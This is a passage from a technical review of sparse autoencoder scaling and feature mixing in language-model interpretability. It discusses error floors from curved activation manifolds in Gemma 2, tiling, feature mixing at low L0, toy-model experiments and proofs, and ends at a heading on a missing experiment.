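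A circle is the simplest example. It lies in a plane, so two active latents can reconstruct any point on it. If only one latent may fire, and the latents point to evenly spaced positions around the circle, the average error is 5% of the vector's squared length with 8 latents, 1.3% with 16 and 0.6% with 24. Extra width makes up for the missing second direction only by having each latent cover a shorter arc.

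Surfaces with more dimensions need far more active latents. Zaher and colleagues count d directions for moving along a d-dimensional surface, plus up to d(d + 1)/2 more in which it can bend. A circle has d = 1 and needs 1 + 1 = 2 directions. With d = 20, the total can reach 20 + 210 = 230, which is more than 50 active latents can cover. The intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26 at the Gemma 2 layers where Zaher and colleagues examined the error floor.

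In their appendix, Zaher and colleagues argue that some error remains even when the dictionary is infinitely large. That seems too strong. As the patches shrink, the surface bends away from each flat piece less and less, and in the limit every activation has a single latent pointing almost exactly at it.

However, the shrinkage can be very slow. Halving the distance between neighbouring latents takes twice as many latents on a curve, four times as many on a two-dimensional surface, and about a million times as many on a 20-dimensional one. No one can train an SAE a million times wider, so in practice the error from a steep surface of this kind would act like a floor. Zaher and colleagues' conclusion is closer to this. They describe a residual that extra width reduces only slowly over trainable widths, and leave open whether it persists at infinite width.

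### Geometry and error across the layers of Gemma 2

To test whether geometry explains real SAE errors, Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of the activations at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. They estimated curvature by fitting one flat space to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another of the same dimension to its 200 nearest. Both spaces fit equally well if the surface is flat, but if it curves, the second misses more of the variation.

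Curvature was the best single predictor of the width exponent they had fitted at each layer for k = 50. It explained 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model and 98% in the 2B model, while intrinsic dimension explained 81% and 88%. Layers with more curvature had smaller exponents, so extra width helped less there.

Such high figures are easier to get than they seem, because geometry and error both change gradually with depth, and any two smooth curves over a few dozen layers can line up. Zaher and colleagues therefore left out blocks of adjacent layers, together with the layers next to them, and predicted the missing exponents. The table gives the R² of those predictions, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

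| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best formula using depth alone | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Geometry clearly predicts better than depth on this harder task. A formula using only curvature, fitted on one model, predicted the exponents of the other with an R² of 0.92 when fitted on 2B and 0.97 when fitted on 9B. Both models belong to the same family, so the relationship may not hold for other families.

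The exponent measures the floor only indirectly. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model, because most layers had SAEs at just two widths. For those six, Google had released SAEs at up to seven widths. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors.

If every ordering were equally likely, both models would match by chance one time in 36. That is suggestive, but the widest SAEs matter most for fitting the error floor, and they were the furthest from convergence. Zaher and colleagues removed data points that contradicted the form of the law, such as errors that rose with width, and most of those points came from the two largest widths.

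These six fits also show why curvature predicts the exponent so well. When the fit included a floor, the exponent was almost the same at all three layers of Gemma 2 2B, 0.38 to 0.40. Without a floor, it fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. So the reducible error shrank at about the same rate at all three layers, but the more curved layers had a higher floor, which made the error seem to shrink more slowly when the fit left the floor out.

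The exponents from the fits with a floor are also more than twice OpenAI's 0.181 for GPT-4. OpenAI measured GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the network, and none of the three layers is at exactly that depth, but the gap between the exponents is far larger than the 0.03 that Zaher and colleagues found when they fitted Gemma without a floor.

### A controlled test with synthetic surfaces

In Gemma 2, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together across layers, so comparing layers cannot separate their effects. Zaher and colleagues therefore generated 150 synthetic surfaces in a 128-dimensional space and set the two properties independently. Intrinsic dimension ranged from 4 to 16. They controlled curvature by adding smooth waves of different heights to a flat space. Thirteen of the surfaces were completely flat.

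They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on each surface at five widths from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule. They analysed only the 113 curved surfaces with an intrinsic dimension d of at least 7, because at lower d, 32 active latents are enough to cover both the surface and the directions into which it bends. Covering both takes 27 directions at d = 6 and 35 at d = 7.

Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, against 9% for curvature. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width, where it alone explained 51% of the variation, against 23% for intrinsic dimension. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with a normalised MSE below 0.00002.

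The result on the flat surface was expected, since 32 active latents can easily span a flat space of 16 dimensions. It confirms that the errors on the other surfaces came from their curvature and not from a fault in the training. The experiment supports the idea that curvature can leave an error even when the data contain no noise, a case where Gao and colleagues' noise hypothesis would predict no floor. In Zaher and colleagues' terms, noise is the opposite extreme, since it is flat but has the highest intrinsic dimension the space allows.

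Zaher and colleagues used only k = 32, so their test does not show how the two effects change with k. The error at 4,096 latents is only an estimate of the floor, since the error might keep falling at larger widths. Each synthetic activation was a single point on one surface, whereas a language model's activation is thought to be a sum of many features. An SAE trained on real activations has to divide its latents among all of those features, which the experiment does not test.

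### When curved features take up the extra latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study this division in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They model SAE training as allocating a fixed number of latents, each to wherever it lowers the loss most. For simplicity, they assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles.

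If every feature is a simple on-off direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best strategy is to cover the most common features first. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so a larger α means that features become rare more quickly. Each new latent then represents a new feature, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where N is the number of latents.

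A curved feature can keep using more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can rebuild every point. But a point halfway between two axes then needs two latents with a strength of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a latent aimed directly at it needs a strength of only 1. Since the penalty is on total strength, dividing the circle among more latents lowers the loss a little. They call this tiling, and the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

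An extra latent can reduce error more by helping to tile a common feature than by capturing a rare one. Suppose a curved feature occurs on 10% of tokens, and its error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ when n latents cover it. Going from 10 latents to 11 lowers that error by 0.0147, which lowers the average error over all tokens by 0.00147. A latent for a simple feature that occurs on one token in 1,000 lowers the average by at most 0.001, so the curved feature gets 14 latents before the rare feature gets its first. A feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 gets a latent only after the curved feature has about 290.

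Michaud and colleagues write the error on curved features as $n^{-\beta}$, and the outcome at large widths depends on β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found still grows in proportion to the width $N$. If β is smaller, the total loss falls only as $N^{-\beta}$, and the number of features found grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents would find only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation with α = 0.5, where the most common feature was curved and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

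The model contains no error floor, but when β is small, the loss falls so slowly that a fitted curve could appear to show one. Michaud and colleagues adapted their equations from a model of neural network training in which β is inversely proportional to the intrinsic dimension of the surface. High-dimensional surfaces would therefore be the most likely to take up latents without reducing the error much, which fits the slow rates that Zaher and colleagues found on their synthetic surfaces.

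Whether this happens in real SAEs is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues say they cannot estimate α or β because they do not know how often a language model's features occur or what shapes they have. In their experiments, when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs did not tile the surface, and the loss stopped improving after a few latents. If real features vary in strength in the same way, curved features may not take up many latents.

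Later evidence suggests that tiling occurs in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) identifies many curved structures in a pretrained language model that affect what the model does, and finds that SAEs often represent them as fragmented groups of latents, with each latent detecting a small region. This doesn't settle how many latents are used for tiling or how much of the error floor it accounts for.

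Counting them is also difficult. Michaud and colleagues expected latents that tile a low-dimensional surface to have nearly identical decoder directions, so they measured how similar each latent's direction is to its closest neighbour's in SAEs trained on language and vision models. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, similar directions alone may not be enough to find such surfaces.

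## Why does too low an L0 make latents mix features?

If an SAE's L0 is too low, a typical token contains more features than the SAE has active latents. Training usually makes the active latents also carry part of the remaining features, because this gives a smaller squared error than reconstructing a few features exactly and leaving out the rest. The latents then reconstruct well but no longer match single features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a version of feature hedging, the merging of correlated features into one latent.

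### A calculation with two features

A hand calculation shows the effect in an idealised SAE. Suppose activations contain only two features, with directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ at right angles, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Latent 1 fires with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is present, and no latent can fire for feature 2. The SAE can still adjust latent 1's decoder direction and the offset, the vector it adds to every reconstruction.

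Because the features are at right angles, the errors along $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be minimised separately. Along $f_1$ the SAE can be exact. Along $f_2$ its reconstruction can take only two values, one for tokens where latent 1 is silent and one for tokens where it fires. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average, so the best value without feature 1 is P(2 given not 1), the probability that feature 2 is present when feature 1 is absent. The best value with feature 1 is P(2 given 1). The offset supplies the first value on every token, and latent 1 has to add the difference:

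$$w_1 = f_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, f_2.$$

The table gives three cases, assuming that feature 1 is present on 40% of tokens. The errors are averages over all tokens, with the best possible offset in each case.

| P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Weight of feature 2 in latent 1 | Error with a clean latent 1 | Error with a mixed latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 0.192 | 0.154 |
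| 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

In the first case, the reconstruction of every token with feature 1 includes half of feature 2, with 0.1 coming from the offset and 0.4 from latent 1. Half of those tokens contain feature 2 in full and half contain none of it, so the reconstruction is wrong on all of them. It still has a lower squared error, because squaring penalises one large miss more than two misses of half the size.

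In the second case, feature 2 is rarer when feature 1 is present, and latent 1 subtracts 0.2 of it. No activation contains a negative amount of feature 2, so the negative weight only cancels most of what the offset has added. The weight is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, that is, when the features are uncorrelated.

The weight depends on which feature is more general. Suppose feature 1 is "golden retriever" and feature 2 is "dog", which is present on 1% of tokens without "golden retriever". P(2 given 1) is 1, so the latent for "golden retriever" takes on 0.99 of "dog". If instead "dog" has the latent and one dog in 20 is a golden retriever, the latent for "dog" takes on only 0.05 of "golden retriever". General features should therefore spread into the latents for specific ones much more than the reverse.

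The calculation is the same whether feature 2 has no latent or has one that is inactive. An SAE with too few latents may have none for feature 2, which is the cause of mixing that *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes. If L0 is too low, feature 2 has a latent, but on some tokens stronger latents take all the active slots. Either way, part of feature 2 is missing from the reconstruction, and if the missing part is correlated with latent 1's activation, changing latent 1's direction lowers the error. The weight will be smaller when feature 2's latent is left out only occasionally, because less of the feature is missing.

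### Five features, starting from the right answer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether trained SAEs behave this way, using their toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2. The features are orthogonal in a 20-dimensional space. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The SAEs had five latents, one for each feature, and used BatchTopK, which allows a fractional average L0 such as 1.8.

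With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. For L0 = 1.8, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the ground-truth SAE. An SAE that starts from random weights may end with wrong latents because it got stuck during training. Starting from the correct latents rules out that explanation, so if the SAE moves away from them, the training loss must be driving the change.

The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a positive component of feature 0 and no component of one another's features, as the calculation predicts for features correlated only with feature 0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reversed the correlations, so that feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same four latents took on a negative component of feature 0.

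With L0 fixed at 1.8, the correlation between features was varied from −0.5 to 0.5. Stronger correlations produced more mixing, which had the same sign as the correlation, and zero correlation produced none. With the correlation fixed at 0.4 or −0.4, mixing increased with each step as L0 was lowered from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents were so deformed that they could hardly be matched to the features.

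A 10% shortage in L0 caused measurable mixing, and a shortage of more than 15% ruined this SAE. These percentages probably do not carry over to language models, because only two features are active on a typical input here. Losing one firing therefore loses half of the content, and the loss is spread over few latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider negative mixing especially harmful because most concepts in language rarely occur together. Their example is a latent for "French poetry" that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". But the two-feature calculation suggests that such cases should be weak. P(2 given 1) can't be negative, so the weight can't fall below minus P(2 given not 1). If "Harry Potter" is present on one token in 10,000, its weight in any other latent of similar strength is at least −0.0001. Negative mixing should therefore matter mainly for common features, like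 all those in the toy model.

### Fifty features at three settings of L0

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, again at right angles. The most common feature is present on about a third of inputs and the rarest on about one in 20. The features have random positive and negative correlations, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents on this model at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

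At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the true features exactly. At 5, every latent mixed in components of correlated features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also had mixed latents, but many still matched true features.

With both SAEs at L0 = 5, the trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had a mean squared error of 2.73 on 100,000 synthetic inputs, while the ground-truth SAE had an error of 4.88. Active features have a strength of about 1 in this model, and the ground-truth SAE keeps the five strongest of 11 and loses six. Each of these weaker features adds about 0.8 to the error, for a total of about 4.8, close to the measured error.

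The comparison is slightly unfair to the ground-truth SAE because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed its offset at zero, while the trained SAE could learn an offset that adds back the average of whatever its latents leave out. Based on the firing probabilities, the best offset would lower the ground-truth SAE's error by roughly 0.6. That leaves about 1.5 of the 2.15 difference, so most of the trained SAE's advantage comes from its latents.

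### Why sparsity-reconstruction plots can favour the wrong SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted reconstruction against L0 for the 50-feature model, comparing SAEs trained at each L0 with the ground-truth SAE with its weights fixed and only its L0 changed. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error, even at L0 = 1, where their latents barely resembled any true feature.

At every L0 below 11, a training method that found exactly the right features would therefore look worse on this plot than one that mixed them, and researchers who relied on the plot would reject the better method. At or above the true L0, the ground-truth SAE can reconstruct every feature, so it no longer looks worse. But nobody knows a language model's true L0, so researchers can't tell which part of a published plot to trust.

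These plots may still be useful, because researchers use them to compare trained SAEs with each other and no one has a ground-truth SAE for a language model. If two methods mix features to about the same degree, the one with the lower error may have learned more. The 50-feature experiment does not test this, because it compares a trained SAE only with an untrained one.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once, and trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. The latents of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, improved their reconstruction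 by exploiting small overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

So of two trained SAEs, the one with the lower error can also be the one whose latents are further from the model's own features. Low L0 is one possible reason, and another is that all of these SAEs had far fewer latents than there were features. The plot still ranks SAEs correctly for someone who only wants to compress activations, since a mixed dictionary gives a closer reconstruction from the same number of latents. It is misleading when lower error is taken as evidence that the latents are closer to the model's features.

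Mixed latents also affect steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. This is meant to strengthen the concept the latent represents. If the latent contains several correlated features, steering strengthens them all, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at the same time. A negative component may push the activation in a direction that has no meaning for the model. They suspect that this mixing helps explain why steering with SAEs has often been disappointing, but they did not test it.

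### Why too high an L0 does different damage

Below the true L0, the correct latents have a higher reconstruction error than nearby mixed ones, so training moves toward the mixed ones. Above the true L0, the correct latents can reconstruct every input, so reconstruction error doesn't push training away from them. Training may still never reach them, because other sets of latents reconstruct just as well.

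For example, take two latents with directions $f_1 + 0.5 f_3$ and $f_1 - 0.5 f_3$. If both fire with strength 0.5, their contributions sum to exactly $f_1$. If a token contains only feature 1 and the SAE has room for an extra active latent, it can use this pair to reconstruct the token without error, although neither latent matches feature 1. With L0 at the true value, there would be no room for the extra latent, and it would displace one for another feature.

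This difference affects what happens when L0 changes during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, one starting at L0 = 20 and the other at L0 = 2. They moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps and held them there for another 5,000. The SAE that started too high ended with the correct features, but the one that started too low still had many incorrect latents.

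Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the latents learned at a low L0 sit in a local minimum, a solution that every small change makes worse, which is hard to leave even after L0 is raised. They did not report whether longer training at the correct L0 would have repaired more of the latents. Even so, anyone unsure of the correct L0 would do better to start with a high value and lower it.

JumpReLU SAEs behaved in broadly the same way on this toy model, but their L0 stayed close to the correct value of 11 across a wide range of penalties per active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit the training method, but a stable L0 was probably easy to get on this toy model. A latent fires only if its squared strength exceeds the penalty, so if all strengths are close to 1, the same latents fire at any penalty well above 0 and well below 1. Strengths in a language model may vary far more, and L0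 would then change more smoothly with the penalty.

### Proofs that squared error favours mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give two proofs about the error itself, to rule out the possibility that the toy results reflect some peculiarity of training. The first concerns two features and an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. In their numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and the remaining 20% are empty. Each feature has strength 1 when it occurs.

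With correct latents, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone but fails to reconstruct feature 2 whenever both occur, so the average error is 0.4. If latent 1 instead points along a mixture of 0.6 feature 1 and 0.4 feature 2, the error is 0.31 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0.08 when both occur, and the average falls to 0.154.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep latent 2 fixed on feature 2 in this example. If latent 2 can move as well, the SAE reduces its error further, to zero, by using one latent for feature 1 alone and another for the combination of both features. Each kind of input that occurs then has its own latent, but no latent represents feature 2 on its own.

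The second proof covers any number of features with a TopK SAE. It starts from the correct latents and tilts latent i by a small amount ε towards feature j. On inputs where latent i fires and feature j is present but its latent has lost its place, the tilt recovers a little of feature j, and the error falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs the error rises only in proportion to ε². For a small enough tilt the gain is larger than the cost. The slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

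$$-2\,\mathbb{P}(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where A is the event that latent i fires and feature j is present without its latent, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative whenever A can happen. The correct latents are therefore not even a local minimum, which explains why the SAE in the five-feature experiment left them.

However, the proof does not explain negative mixing. Strengths are always positive, so the slope always favours a positive tilt, even between features that are uncorrelated or tend to exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features, but this does not follow from their formula. The two-feature calculation suggests that the missing piece is the offset, which trained SAEs have but their proofs leave out. Without an offset, a latent has nothing to subtract from. With an offset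 that supplies the average missing amount of feature j, the slope depends on the covariance between latent i's activation and the amount still missing, and that covariance can be positive or negative.

A TopK SAE can mix features even when k equals the true L0, because event A can happen whenever a single input contains more than k features. If the five features of the small toy model each occurred independently on 40% of inputs, the true L0 would be 2, but about 32% of inputs would contain more than two features. By the proof, a TopK SAE with k = 2 should therefore also move away from the correct latents. BatchTopK largely avoids this because the number of active latents can vary between inputs, so TopK may be more prone to mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK too, but all their experiments used BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

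### Merging and splitting without a training procedure

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 theory paper, examines which failures come from the sparse reconstruction objective and which come from the encoder, the optimiser or a lack of data. It studies the objective averaged over the whole distribution of activations, which rules out limited data and imperfect training as causes. In its model, each feature is a direction with a positive strength, and features add up linearly. A candidate latent does well if much of the still unexplained activation projects onto it above a threshold.

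Even in this setting, the objective can favour merging several features into one direction or splitting one feature between several. Feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, arises instead when latents are chosen in sequence, because each choice changes what remains for the next latent to explain. The paper concludes that sparse reconstruction recovers the true features only when the inputs have a suitable structure, for example when a single feature dominates each event a latent responds to.

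This claim is broader than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. If the structure of the inputs alone can cause merging, a correct L0 may be necessary but not sufficient for recovering the features. The exact recovery at L0 = 11 in the 50-feature model would then depend partly on how simple that model is.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* also separates finding a feature's direction from finding the inputs on which it is present, which researchers often treat as the same thing. In the two-feature calculation, latent 1 fires exactly when feature 1 is present, but its direction is wrong. A latent can also point exactly along a feature and still miss the inputs where the feature is weak, because the L0 budget is already used up. Reading only the texts on which latent 1 fires would not reveal that its direction mixes features.

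Sparsity can also distort latents without changing the reconstruction error. *C²R* (2026) includes a lemma that L1 penalties and TopK both favour splitting and absorption over the correct latents when the two reconstruct equally well. With correct latents, a token about a golden retriever needs both "dog" and "golden retriever" to fire. With absorption, a single latent carries both, so a TopK SAE can use another latent to reconstruct a different feature. Absorption therefore helps by using fewer latents for the same content, whereas mixing caused by a low L0 directly reduces the error on features that have lost their latents.

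*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives conditions under which the true features are the lowest-loss solution to sparse reconstruction. These conditions depend on how sparse the features are, how many latents there are and which activation function the SAE uses. This result is compatible with the results on mixing, since a low L0 limits how many features an SAE can reconstruct at once.

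Theory predicts that latents merge features by analysing the solution that minimises the SAE's training objective, but trained SAEs may not reach that solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 3,300 training runs on synthetic features, some of which occur only together with others. The runs varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and how often one feature was nested within another, and the trained SAEs did not necessarily reach the minimum. Proofs can therefore show what the objective favours, but experiments are still needed to establish what SAEs learn in training.

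### What the toy models assume

Most of these toy models have no superposition, because their features lie at right angles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the five-feature experiment with small overlaps between features. They had to raise L0 from 1.8 to 1.9, because the overlaps made the task harder and 1.8 damaged the SAE too much. The latents again picked up positive or negative components of other features, depending on the correlation, but with more noise. When they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, a measure of overlap between latents still pointed to roughly the true L0.

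All of their toy models also build activations by adding up fixed directions, an assumption that curved features do not fit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that when a feature has two or more dimensions, an SAE that gives each latent one direction will split it across several latents. The number of latents that should fire then no longer equals the number of features present, which makes the true L0 harder to define.

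Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that simple toy models are enough for their purpose, because an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. This reasoning supports the claim that too low an L0 causes mixing, but not the claim that the right L0 gives correct latents, since an SAE that succeeds under ideal conditions may still fail under harder ones. In their larger benchmark, with overlapping, correlated and hierarchical features, none of the five kinds of SAE recovered the features perfectly, although the tested range of L0 included the true value of 34.

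The toy models also assume a known number of features, and in most of them the SAE has exactly one latent for each. A language model has an unknown number of features, probably more than any SAE has latents. If there are more features than latents, the best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents mixed features least at an L0 of around 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even at that L0, the latents were still partly mixed.

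## Can a wider autoencoder make up for too low an L0?

A wider SAE probably can't make up for too low an L0. Extra width can repair mixing when an SAE has fewer latents than the language model has features. When the SAE has enough latents but too few are allowed to fire at once, extra width still lowers the reconstruction error, but it can do so by adding latents for combinations of features. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether width can compensate for low L0, so the answer rests on toy models, a short calculation and studies of wide SAEs whose correct L0 is unknown.

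### Too few latents

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with a single latent on activations containing two orthogonal features. Both features had strength 1, and feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs. The latent always learned feature 1, but it also learned part of feature 2 unless the two features occurred independently.

| How the features occur | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Feature 2 in the latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
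|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | Does not help |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Can remove it |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | Does not help |

The signs agree with the two-feature calculation in the previous section. When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, its component in the latent was about a quarter as large as feature 1's. The earlier formula gives a ratio of 0.2 because it assumes that the latent fires with the same value whenever feature 1 is present. Here the encoder also tilts towards feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present, and the best ratio is slightly larger. It is 0.24 if the encoder and decoder directions are equal and there is no offset.

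The last column depends on when the tilted latent fires. With positively correlated features, feature 2 occurs alone on 7.5% of inputs, and a latent tilted towards it can fire on those inputs too. An L1 penalty discourages this extra firing, so mixing appeared at a penalty of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. If feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, the tilt causes no extra firing for the penalty to discourage. A negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often either.

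A stronger penalty is therefore a weak remedy, because it works only when the correlation is positive and fairly low, but language has many hierarchies, such as "dog" and "golden retriever", and many concepts that rarely occur together. A stronger penalty also lowers L0, which can itself cause mixing.

A second latent did better. With the same positive and negative correlations and a weak penalty, SAEs with two latents learned both features exactly.

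### Hedging in language models

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had no list of a language model's true features, so they measured how existing latents change when an SAE gets new ones. If an old latent was carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent should lose that part, and its own decoder direction should shift along the new latent's decoder direction.

They trained an SAE with L latents on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 more latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the decoder directions of latent i in the two versions. The hedging degree is

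$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. For example, if a latent pointed along feature 1 plus 0.2 of feature 2, and moved to feature 1 alone once feature 2 had its own latent, it would contribute about 0.2, less the small random part. A positive h means more movement towards the new latents than chance would produce.

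The measure uses decoders because absorption, which also occurs among related features, changes the more general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

In SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, but it never reached zero. In an earlier experiment on the same layer, an SAE grew from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for random directions.

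They also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component of the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such stylesheets. Hedging should be strong in a pair like this, since stylesheets are one of several things that "rel" can link to.

The fall in h with width is evidence that wider SAEs hedge less, but it probably overstates the improvement. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE with 128 latents by half and one with 65,536 by 0.1%, so in the larger SAE the new latents cover only a tiny part of what is still missing. The score also depends on how many latents are added. At a width of 8,192, it kept rising until the researchers added about 250. A low h at a large width means that the next 64 features were barely mixed into the old latents, but it doesn't measure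 how much all the remaining features contribute together.

### More latents do not mean more active latents

A sufficient width did not prevent mixing in the toy experiments on low L0, where each SAE already had one latent per feature.

Widening an SAE can even make its L0 too low. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature model, the best L0 was about 7.6 with 25 latents and 11 with 50, so doubling the width and keeping L0 at 7.6 would give the SAE about 30% too few active latents. They expect the best L0 to generally rise with width, because a wider SAE has latents for more of the features present on each token.

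A small example shows what extra latents do when L0 is too low. Suppose an SAE has k = 1 and no offset, and there are two features at right angles, each with strength 1. A third of inputs contain only feature 1, a third only feature 2, and a third both, so the true L0 is 1.33.

| Latents | Decoder directions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both correct | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.33 |
| Two, with the lowest possible error | $f_1 + 0.62 f_2$ and $f_2$ | 0.13 |
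| Three | $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 |

With two correct latents, the SAE loses one feature whenever both are present. Tilting latent 1 towards feature 2, the mixing described in the previous section, removes more than half of the error. Adding a third latent for the pair removes all of the error. When both features are present, latents 1 and 2 each score 1 and the pair latent scores 1.41, so the pair latent fires and rebuilds the input exactly.

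With the extra latent, latents 1 and 2 point exactly along their features, which would help someone who wants to steer the model with them. But latent 1 no longer fires when both features are present, so it misses half of the inputs that contain feature 1. The mixed latent 1 fired on all of them. The pair latent matches no feature. Widening the autoencoder has replaced an error in latent 1's direction with an error in when it fires, and the reconstruction error is zero, so the problem can't be detected from it.

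The correct latents survive in this example only because each feature sometimes occurs alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where they would be lost, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes and every input has one of each. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one. If k is 1, the nine-latent SAE reconstructs every input perfectly but has no latent for "blue" or "square".

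The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs. Even with a latent for every pair, an SAE with L0 = 5 could not cover a typical input with 11 active features, because five pairs cover at most ten. Some latents would have to represent three features, and there are 19,600 sets of three. An SAE doesn't need a latent for every combination, since covering the most frequent ones lowers its average error, but a language model has far more than 50 features.

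When L0 is too low, it is also better to use new latents for combinations of features than for new features. Suppose an input has 11 features of strength 1 and the five active latents each correctly represent one of them, leaving an error of 6. A latent for another feature of the same strength can't lower the error, because it can fire only by displacing one of the five. A latent for a pair of the features already represented replaces two latents, which makes room for another feature and lowers the error to 5. The same reasoning applies to mixed latents, though the gain would be smaller.

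*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, similarly warns that the sparsity penalty may lead wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of existing features, perhaps in place of new ones.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that as an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and an unrestricted encoder gets wider, its latents represent finer and finer categories until every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent, much as in Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide SAE. The argument requires a width of about half the square of the number of data points, so it shows the trend as width grows, not what a trainable SAE would learn.

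### The missing experiment

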